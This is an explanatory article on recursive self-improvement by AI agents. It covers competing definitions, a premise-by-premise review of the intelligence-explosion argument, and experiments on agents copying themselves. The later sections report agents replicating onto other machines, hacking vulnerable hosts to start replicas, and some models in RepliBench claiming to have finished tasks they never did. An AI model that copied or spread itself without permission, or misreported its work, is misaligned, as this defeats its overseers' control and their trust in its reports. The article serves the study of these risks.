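# Recursive self-improvement by an AI agent that copies and upgrades its own system

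## What an AI agent would have to copy and improve

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and so becomes better at making the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965. For decades the idea remained theoretical, because no program could do more than a small part of the work of building AI. Current systems write software, run experiments and help train other models, and in 2026 researchers published a series of surveys on AI that improves AI.

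In one version of recursive self-improvement, an agent that can do whatever its developers did reproduces the system it runs on and improves the copy, which could then do the same. How plausible this is depends partly on what that system contains, because some parts are easy for a program to copy but hard to change, while others are hard to copy but easy to change.

### The parts of a base system

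An AI agent works on a task in a loop. It observes its surroundings (files, a web page, an error message), chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classes a language model as an agent if it runs in such a loop with tools and memory, but not if it only answers once. A learning agent is an agent whose abilities come from training. Its base system is everything that produces its behaviour: the model's weights, the training code and data, the software around the model, and the computers that run it all.

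The weights are the numbers inside a neural network, often hundreds of billions of them, that hold what the model has learned. In pre-training, developers gather an enormous body of text and have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training code calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. The network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning because they all help with prediction. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

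A pre-trained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions with good answers or records of an agent using its tools correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating examples. Each attempt receives a score, and the training code shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model trained to predict human ratings, or an automatic check such as a test suite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists many variants. One compares several attempts at the same problem. If three out of eight attempts at a sum are right, training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. In another, the model writes solutions,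 a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on them, so it supplies part of its own training material.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have traditionally frozen a model's weights after training and before deployment. An agent that seems to learn during a long task is therefore usually using notes and earlier results in its context, while its weights stay the same.

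The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the ordinary software that turns the model into an agent. At each step it combines the instructions, the task and the relevant history into one text, passes that text to the model, carries out the operation the model requests, and adds the result to the history. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Both definitions describe an agent as it runs. To repeat its developers' work, an agent would also need the training code, the data and the computers, so these count as parts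 of the base system too.

An agent cannot duplicate computers by copying a file, as it can the other parts of its system. Computing power also limits how good a model the training can produce. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's error in predicting unseen text falls as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Each doubling of computing power typically removes about the same small fraction of the avoidable error, so each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. A lower prediction error does not by itself show how well a model will do a particular job.

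### Why weights resemble compiled code

Programmers write software as human-readable source code, which a compiler translates into machine instructions that people mostly cannot read. Anyone who has the compiled file can copy and run it, but changing what it does is harder, so a programmer who wants a new feature goes back to the source.

Copying a model's weights means copying a large file, which any suitable computer can run, but no line in the file shows how the model plans a task or where its knowledge of chemistry is stored. Researchers can trace and alter some of a model's internal features, but they can't yet redesign a model the way an engineer redesigns a program. The usual way to change a model is to train it further, or to alter the training code and data and train a new one. The training code and the scaffold are source code, so an agent that can program can open them, edit a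 function and run the tests. Chen, Wang and Qu call the scaffold "externally inspectable and editable", and the agent itself may edit it. Ren and colleagues see this as the main difference from older self-improving programs, which had to search through "assembly-like code or raw synaptic weights" for a useful change. A model that works in natural language has far fewer candidates to consider, because it never proposes most random edits.

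The comparison fails in two ways. Compiling takes minutes and keeps the programmer's meaning, whereas training is expensive and produces behaviour that nobody wrote down in advance. A trained model can also be trained further, so an agent that held only its own weights could still fine-tune them if it had some training software and suitable data. However, it could not rebuild itself from scratch or redo an early design choice without the original recipe or a substitute it had made itself.

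An agent can therefore improve itself by changing either its scaffold or its weights. Scaffold changes are quick, cheap and easy to undo, but they tend to be specific to the situation they were developed in. Weight changes are slow and expensive, but Ren and colleagues describe their effects as more stable and more general.

### Retrying, lasting change, a better improver, a successor

Writers use "self-improvement" for several different things. An agent that writes a program, sees a test fail, reads the error message and fixes the fault has improved the program but not itself. The same holds when developers let a model reason for longer or produce fifty answers and pick the best one. Niu and colleagues observe that such extra computation typically leaves no lasting change after the model answers. Even the gain on the task is uncertain without some outside check. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an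 influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes make a right answer wrong.

A lasting improvement helps the agent with later tasks. The agent might record in its memory that a certain software library fails on large files, add a tool that it will use again, or supply successful attempts as training data for updating its weights. The procedure that produced these changes may itself be unchanged.

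That procedure is the improver: whatever proposes changes to the base system, tests them and decides which to keep. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot that learns to grasp. If the robot updates its grasping from failed attempts, it grasps better. If the system also notices that its training data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes the way it selects experience, and keeps that change for later training, then it has altered the process by which it learns. In their notation

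x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t); φ(t)) and φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t)),

where x is what the robot has learned, D its experience in round t, φ the improver, U the update that the improver carries out and R the revision of the improver. Ordinary learning is the case in which φ stays the same. The loop becomes recursive when the revised φ from the second equation goes back into the first and governs the next update.

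A robot's skill at its job is easy to distinguish from its skill at improving itself. For an agent that writes software, the two overlap, because it uses the same skill to solve a user's programming task and to edit its own scaffold. But the evidence does not show that better programmers are always better improvers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's own test score diverges from the performance of the versions descended from it.

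Instead of editing the system it runs on, an agent can build a successor, which might be a larger model with a different design and newly trained weights. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilisational risk, recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself, and can happen through a research system made up of agents, people, automated tests and computers. Even if a successor outperforms its maker on every other task, that does not show it is better at making successors.

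### What a better improver does to the numbers

Suppose an agent's ability is scored on a scale with no upper limit. If its improver stays the same, the agent gains 5 points each round, or 5n points after n rounds. If the improver gets 10% better each round, the gains are 5, 5.5, 6.05 and so on, which total 50 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) after n rounds. In the last column of the table, the improver also gets 10% better each round, but the easy improvements are made first, so the same skill yields 20% less than it did the round before. Each gain is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the previous one.

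| Rounds | Points gained, improver unchanged | Points gained, step grows by a tenth | Points gained, better improver but harder improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 79.7 | 30.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 286.4 | 38.4 |
| 30 | 150 | 822.5 | 40.8 |

After three rounds, ordinary measurement noise could hide the difference between 15 and 16.6 points, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of which case applies. By round thirty, the growing step has produced more than five times the total gain of the constant step. The last column never passes 42 points, even though its improver gets better each round. In round two, for example, it gains 4.4 points, while the old improver would have gained 4 from the same remaining improvements.

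An older definition does not separate these cases. The entry on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, contrasts a "linear succession of improvements" with the case in which an agent improves its ability to improve. It concludes that each step will then yield exponentially more than the one before. That follows only if the improver gets better at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a revised improver beat the original, but the gains of both shrank. Even when each round yields more than the last, progress per year can slow if each round also takes twice as long as the one before.

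### How the 2026 surveys define it

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the core of the definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In the 2000s, he reserved the term for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues follow this usage in their surveys, where the system has to revise its improver, retain the revision and use it in later rounds.

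Zhou and colleagues use a looser definition. A system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications, even if the procedure for choosing changes stays as its programmers wrote it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which reviews 45 systems, finds that the improvement procedure is "almost always a fixed program". Much of what builders call recursive self-improvement would therefore meet this definition but fail the stricter one, which requires the procedure to change too. Such systems can still be useful, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng stress that a fixed improver can deliver gains that accumulate and recur.

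A further disagreement is whether a changed improver has to be a better one. Han and colleagues deal with this by grading the evidence from L0 to L3:

- L0: the agent adapts within one task and the adaptation then disappears.
- L1: it keeps an ability that helps in later, independent tasks.
- L2: it revises part of its improver, and the revision governs later updates.
- L3: the revised improver produces larger gains than the old one from the same starting point, with the same resources and under independent tests.

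Few studies test for L3. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claim a better improver, and 23 of those report some related comparison, but only 4 ran an earlier and a later improver on identical starting systems with a matched budget. Without a common starting point, a comparison cannot show whether a better result came from a better improver or a better starting system. These counts cover only what the papers report, and researchers may have run tests they left out.

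Chen, Wang and Qu instead draw the boundary by how a system judges whether a change is an improvement. If a fixed outside test decides, they call it bounded self-refinement. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also modifies the criteria or the machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. This definition is in tension with L3, which requires independent tests, but the two are compatible if outsiders measure the results and keep their measurements out of the improvement loop.

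The definitions differ most on the role of people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term whenever AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help more, using "self" in a structural sense. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. Han and colleagues describe human involvement separately, so it does not affect the level. A laboratory in which AI does most of the experiments while staff choose the goals could therefore qualify under the first definition but not under Anthropic's. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) found roughly this division of labour across hundreds of studies, with AI systems planning, coding, experimenting and repairing while people still largely determine the goals and what counts as progress.

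## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that an agent could copy its own system, improve the copy and so begin a long series of improvements has five premises:

1. A learning agent can acquire the skills that its developers used to build it.
2. With those skills, it can reproduce its base system.
3. It can also find changes that make the copy more capable than itself.
4. The more capable copy is better at this same work of finding improvements.
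5. Nothing stops the repetition until the agents are far beyond human ability.

If all five premises are true, each agent builds a better one, and the series ends with one far more capable than humans. Different writers supplied the premises between 1959 and 2010, and most of them were not thinking of today's learning agents.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what is possible, and could be true even if each new version took ten years to build. Premise 4 affects the pace, because it is about whether later rounds can gain more than earlier ones. Premise 5 is about how long the series runs. Predicting dates also requires an assumption about how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that a model of self-improvement cannot reach infinite growth by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

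Writers who accept much the same premises therefore disagree widely about speed. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected the decisive rise to take weeks or hours. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed decades for each major step, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he also separates growth in intelligence from growth in speed. If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, although the researchers get faster without getting any cleverer. Physical limits would end such a series early. Conversely, each generation could be cleverer than the last but take just as long to build.

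Critics usually dispute the pace of improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, argues against the claim that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, and that this will cause a break in human history. Someone could reject that claim and still accept premises 1 to 3.

### Two generations of an invented agent

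Suppose a company has an agent, A, that solves 50% of a fixed set of research problems. The company gives A its own weights, training code, data and scaffold, lends it a large cluster of chips, and asks it to build a better agent.

A reads the code, runs the training recipe on a small model, and fixes errors until it gets the results its developers got. This takes the skills of a machine-learning engineer (premise 1). A then copies its weights to other machines and sets up the scaffold there to run a second A, which is not yet any better than the first (premise 2).

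Over the next two weeks, A tests 200 changes to the training code on small models and finds six that help. It combines the six and spends six weeks training a full-sized model, B, using as much computing power as its own training took. B solves 55% of the problems (premise 3).

The company now gives B the same job. To find out whether B is a better improver, the company starts it on the original code with the same limit of 200 tests that A had. If B finds nine helpful changes, premise 4 holds for this pair. If B finds six, the company has a better problem-solver but no sign of a better improver. Either way, B can then work on the newest code and train a third agent, C.

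The claim that C will build D, and D will build E, relies on premise 5. Two generations are little evidence for it, because the helpful changes may run out or the company may stop paying. A faster agent also may not make the series much faster. In the example, if B finishes testing in one week instead of two, training still takes six weeks, so the round shrinks only from eight weeks to seven.

### Acquiring the developers' skills

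The idea that a machine could take over its designers' work goes back to I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had designed a machine that was "good enough", they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He did not specify how good the machine had to be.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Premise 1 is therefore true by definition for an ultraintelligent machine, but whether and when anyone will build one is uncertain. Good thought it would happen by 2000.

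The definition is stricter than the argument requires, since an agent with no talent for diplomacy or poetry might still be an excellent AI researcher. Chalmers points out that the series could in principle start well below human level, with any system that can build a significantly better one. He adds that humans are the clearest candidates for such a system, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent qualifies.

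The order in which AI systems acquire skills matters here too. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers because, as he explained in *Self-improving AI* (2007), automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. But by 2026, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, developers were using AI to help write the code for new AI systems. Programming is only one of the skills that premise 1 requires, but Hall expected it to come late.

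### From an equal copy to a better one

An agent that can copy its own system cannot necessarily improve it. Hall supposes that people can build an AI equal to a person. That AI could build another equal to itself, and so on forever, without any of them surpassing the first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes the field's fundamental open problem as whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

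Good's argument is one way to show that a machine could design something better than itself. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something better than anything people could have designed. That includes the machine itself, since people designed it. The argument works only if the machine is already a better designer than the people who made it, so it doesn't apply to an agent that merely equals its developers.

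Chalmers offers a second way, which applies to an agent roughly as capable as its developers. He calls a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Developers usually still have ideas for improvements when they release one version and begin the next, so an agent with the same skills could continue their work.

Some methods of producing intelligence fail this test. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but becoming better at reproduction would not give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, also fails, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to pass, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

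Developers build current agents with machine learning, a method they have improved many times, which supports premise 3. But Chalmers's definition includes the word "easily", so a method that can be improved only with great effort might not count. He also considers the possibility that human-level intelligence is a local peak with no easy path upward, or that people can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. He finds neither very plausible, partly because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper limit.

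### Whether a better agent is a better improver

A compiler shows how premise 3 can hold while premise 4 fails. Some compilers also make the programs they translate run faster, and a programmer can apply such a compiler to its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes it perhaps 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. The improved compiler runs faster, but it can detect only the same kinds of waste as before, and earlier passes have already removed those.

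Yudkowsky describes a different kind of change, in which an ordinary programming task alters the AI that does it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm. The AI can install the new one and then use its better memory for everything it does, including designing further algorithms. If the programmer had asked for a chess program instead, writing it would have left the AI itself unchanged.

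Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases k further neutrons on average. A tiny difference in k decides whether the reaction grows or dies out. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons is about 400 times larger if k is 1.0006, but falls to about one four-hundredth if k is 0.9994. He concluded that self-improvement would almost certainly either stall or race ahead, because steady progress at a human pace would need an improbably exact balance. The comparison explains why a threshold might exist, but the calculation holds k constant, and in AI research k could fall as the easier improvements run out.

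Chalmers states premise 4 more exactly. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version that avoids the disputed notion of general intelligence. Let G(x) be system x's score at some ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x can create. The argument then needs two conditions:

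- People can create a system that outscores them, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
- Whenever one system in the series outscores another by some ratio on G, it also outscores it by at least that ratio on G′.

Suppose people score 100 at programming and can build a system that scores 110 but no higher, a ratio of 1.1. By the second condition, the most that system can build is at least 1.1 times the human limit of 110, or 121. The system that scores 121 can build one that scores at least 133.1, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations at this ratio, or seven if each system doubles its maker's score.

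The arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is about the conditions, mainly the second. Chalmers himself calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption and the most promising place to resist the argument. Gains might halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and the series would then level off about 21% above its starting point. More intelligent systems also might not be better designers.

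He defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was small on any scale that includes animals and machines, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a ratio that has to hold through seven generations, let alone 49, because it stays within one species and Turing drew on mathematics that other people had built up.

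Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human ability. The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, each generation in the same series would add an equal step, and the ratio between successive scores would shrink towards one. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

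His version with G also shows that an explosion in one ability need not spread to others. An agent's programming could improve enormously while its scientific judgement lagged behind, and how closely such abilities are correlated is an empirical question.

### What could stop the repetition

Premise 5 requires the improvements to continue for a long time. Hall asks whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory.

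Many AI researchers thought there was no such level. They called the belief in a machine that improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt to build one had stalled. The best-known case is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that used rules of thumb to make discoveries and could also revise those rules. According to Yudkowsky, the revised rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further revisions, but then progress stopped.

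Hall reviews two other arguments against universality. One is that animals learn a great deal but always reach a limit. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. The other concerns inductive bias, the tendency of any learner to favour some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what the system can learn, while a weak one makes learning too slow for sizeable problems.

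Hall answers by pointing to the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become attached to their own theories, but science as a whole has repeatedly escaped the limits of its members because someone with a different bias eventually tries the approach the others missed. Hall reasons that if developers can build one AI with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, with no obvious limit on what it could learn. He regards this as the most compelling argument on either side.

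Hall's analysis supports a slower process than the one Good described. Hall argues that human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be many of them, before self-improvement could compound without limit. His example, the history of science, is much stronger evidence that a group of fixed minds can keep learning than that minds can keep redesigning themselves. Science has accumulated knowledge for centuries while human brains have stayed almost the same, and Yudkowsky insists that inventing science is different from rewriting the circuits that do the thinking.

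A system that can create a more intelligent one might still not do so. Chalmers calls anything that prevents this a "defeater". War or an energy shortage could stop the work, people could forbid it, or the AI systems could be disinclined to build successors. Chalmers thinks defeaters involving motivation are the most likely. He concludes only that superintelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters, which is a weaker claim than premise 5.

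### Human childhood as a precedent

*AI self-improvement is possible*, a post from 2023, tries to show that self-improvement from a low starting point has already happened in every human child. It begins with the puzzle that children take longer than young animals to learn basic actions such as walking, and longer than any other animal to reach adulthood, yet end up far more capable.

One explanation is that people inherit a better neural architecture and then learn from reward and punishment as other animals do. The post rejects this because, if a better architecture were the whole explanation, human infants should learn quickly. Exceptionally able adults were, on average, more able as children, and artificial networks that finish with better results usually do better early in training too.

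The post then tries to rule out the alternatives. Body growth cannot account for the delay, since horses are larger and reach full size sooner. Brain networks with many more layers would slow people's reactions, but human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size. A bigger brain does not seem to be enough either, because dolphins and elephants are fairly intelligent and neither has come near human ability. The remaining possibility, according to the post, is that children first build simple mental systems, which then generate or modify more capable ones, a process that is slow at first but brings benefits later.

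A second argument starts from inner conflict. A woman who is trying to lose weight eats the cakes in front of her, although she consciously does not want to. Some hunger system has overruled her deliberate plans. That system also has access to what she knows, because she would not try to eat a cake she knew was plastic. According to the post, this suggests that such monitoring systems are too adaptable to be hard-wired and that they come from an earlier stage of the same building process. They are also less capable than the systems they monitor. If both inferences are right, a less capable stage has produced a more capable one.

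The post estimates that an AI could go through the equivalent development in five minutes to a day if it ran fully in parallel, or longer if it had to do some of the work in sequence. The estimate is based on hardware speed. Signals travel about a million times faster in wires than in most nerve fibres, and a millionfold speed-up would turn 18 years into about nine and a half minutes. But signal speed is a poor guide to learning speed, since large models already run on fast chips and still take weeks or months to train.

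One reader objected that slow development is simply a matter of biology. A baby born with more than half of its adult brain size would need about three more months in the womb, and the birth would endanger the mother. This could explain why newborns are helpless, but it does less to explain why childhood lasts well over a decade. The post's argument by elimination is also weaker because it omits the possibility that children need those years to learn language and skills from other people.

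The precedent also differs from what premises 2 and 5 describe. A child does not build a second brain, and development levels off in adulthood. The post addresses a related objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that neither people nor institutions have improved themselves into ultra-intelligence. It argues that small biological changes separate early apes from humans, and average people from geniuses, so gains do not seem to be shrinking around the human level. But evolution made those changes, so they do not show that an adult mind can keep raising its own ability. At most, the argument from childhood supports premise 3 for systems that start below human level.

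### Seed AI and neural networks

Yudkowsky originally had in mind a "seed AI", a program that its programmers design from the start to understand, modify and improve itself (*Levels of organization in general intelligence*, 2007). He expected it to improve only small parts of itself at first, using clear measures of success that the programmers supplied, while the programmers did most of the work. The program would contribute more as it came to understand more of its design.

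LessWrong's entry on *recursive self improvement* lists neural networks among the architectures that would have more difficulty improving themselves, because nobody designed them for that purpose. Good, however, had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was closer to the systems that developers went on to build.

By 2023, critics were using the mismatch between seed AI and neural networks as an objection to the whole argument. A seed AI would improve itself by finding a badly written memory algorithm in its source code and replacing it, but a neural network's weights contain no such code. Critics concluded that AI could still help train its successors, but that each round would take too much time and money for a sudden takeoff.

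Defenders replied that the agent does not have to read its own weights. It can instead improve the training code, the data or the network's design, and then train a new model with the better memory. The objection therefore does not refute Premise 3, which requires only that the agent find changes that make the copy better.

The critics also answered that changes to training code might not help much and can be expensive to test. If an agent needed 3,000 full training runs to find a better design, and each run cost $2 million, a single generation would cost $6 billion. Agent A in the example avoided this by testing its changes on small models, but that works only if changes that help a small model also help a large one. The objection therefore weakens predictions of rapid self-improvement more than it weakens the claim that self-improvement is possible.

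Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defends the conclusion without relying on seed AI. In his view, the important prediction was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed people, and self-rewriting code was only one way for that to happen. He points to human evolution, in which natural selection took our ancestors past some threshold that chimpanzees did not cross, and people then developed science and technology without redesigning their brains. Something similar could happen to an AI that developers had improved by ordinary training, with self-modification playing a part only later.

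With this reply, the argument no longer depends on a type of program that nobody has built, but the word "rapidly" still needs support. A program that could rewrite itself in minutes gave a clear reason to expect a takeoff within weeks or hours. Human evolution gives a less direct reason, since it is a single case and people took tens of thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers.

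## Copying: duplicating, rebuilding and running more instances

An agent could reproduce its base system in three ways:

- Duplicating: it copies the weights and scaffold to another computer and starts them there.
- Rebuilding: it runs the original training code on the original data to produce new weights.
- Re-creating: it has only a description, such as a research paper, and writes the code and gathers the data itself.

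A duplicate has the same weights as the original model, while a rebuilt model has similar abilities but different weights, because training starts from random numbers. A model re-created from a description may differ more, since descriptions leave out many details. Duplicating a model requires no knowledge of how training works. An agent that can rebuild its system is closer to improving it, because it can change one part of the training process and run the whole process again.

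### The cost of each

Duplicating a model, rebuilding it and running more instances take very different amounts of resources. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a copying experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in about 20 minutes. The researchers' machine had eight Nvidia A100 chips and could run two full copies at once, so each copy needed about four chips.

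Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb. For this model that comes to

6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

An A100 chip might sustain 125 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum. At that rate, one chip would need almost 2,000 years to rebuild the model, and 10,000 chips would need 72 days. The machine that could hold two duplicates would need about 250 years.

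This estimate covers a single successful pre-training run and excludes fine-tuning, failed runs and data collection. To re-create the model, the agent would need to run enough experiments to work out the details missing from the description, then do a similar final run unless it knew a more efficient method.

### Tests of duplication

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University built one agent on Qwen2.5-72B and another on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same computer, and gave it a folder containing its own weights and scaffold. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second working agent that did not depend on the first. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five of ten. With so few trials, the Llama agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

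The failures show that the task involves more than copying files. In three trials the Llama agent had no workable plan. For example, it did not realise that the copy would need its own running model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down the model it was running on. When the researchers told the agents to pass the instruction to replicate on to their copies, some of the copies also copied themselves.

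In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the same group (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then tested 32 systems on a harder version of the task. The agent had to gain access to a separate target machine, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion.

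Both studies used models with downloadable weights. An agent that uses a model through a company's online service can copy only its scaffold. If the company switches off the server, both the original and the copy stop working.

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the abilities an agent would need to spread across the internet without help. The agent would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, set itself up on new machines, and keep running there. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 evaluations of these abilities. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only nine when just the hardest versions were counted. Models were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

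According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models scored above 60% by the summer of 2025. AISI still considered real-world success unlikely at that time, because an agent would have to complete many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Scores on separate tasks can overstate the chance of completing such a sequence. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of ten independent steps and could not retry any, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time.

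Some of RepliBench's results may also be too low. AISI saw some models refuse a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, and saw others claim to have finished without doing anything.

### How realistic the tests are

Pan and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their own, stronger models posed minimal risk of self-replication. They argued that the companies had published too little about their scaffolds for others to check their results. But the tasks also differed. The Fudan agents could access their own weights and had machines ready to receive them, whereas a model inside a company would first have to get its weights out of the company's systems.

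The instruction to replicate is artificial too, since few users would give it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents manage services on a computer cluster built to resemble a commercial one. The agents receive ordinary goals, such as spreading a workload evenly, and the researchers observe whether they copy themselves to achieve those goals. This is a better test of whether an agent would copy itself unprompted, which is a separate question from whether it can.

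The Fudan experiments are weak evidence that an AI could escape and spread, because the researchers supplied most of what an escaping model would lack. The argument about self-improvement does not assume an escape, however. In the example of agent A, the company supplies everything the agent needs, much as the Fudan researchers did. The experiments therefore show that duplication with permission was already possible in 2024, with models far weaker than today's.

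In experiments from 2026, AI agents came closer to spreading without human help. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested agents on networks of vulnerable machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that agents broke into the machines, copied their own weights onto them and started replicas that could continue the attack. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI acting on its own.

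In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers studied whether a model could spread through cheap internet-connected devices, without a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models of 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the researchers had left out a login check and called the result an upper bound.

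They also ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. Models small enough for cheap devices cannot yet reliably complete the replication sequence, and the one that completed it is larger. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. Such a population might be hard to shut down, but at these speeds it would be poor at research.

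### Reproducing published research

Rebuilding a leading model is too expensive to serve as a routine test. Researchers instead measure whether agents can reproduce published studies, most of which need far less computing power.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a study from its original code. The agent receives the files behind a paper, installs the software they depend on, runs the code and answers questions about the output. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best agent scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recounts this in *Automating AI Research*, an essay arguing that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering side of AI development.

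Getting unfamiliar research code to run is a large part of rebuilding a system, and agents can now do it reliably at the scale CORE-Bench tests. Training a leading model involves difficulties that CORE-Bench doesn't cover. Some chips fail during the run, and a mistake in the data may go unnoticed until much of the money has been spent. An agent also needs the training data, which may include licensed text and ratings that the developers paid people to write.

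PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well agents can re-create the work in 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Agents must write the code from scratch and run the experiments, and a grader scores the result against a detailed list of requirements. At release, the best agent averaged 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work. These scores show how much harder re-creation was than rerunning code in early 2025, but they predate several generations of models and are a weak guide to the gap now.

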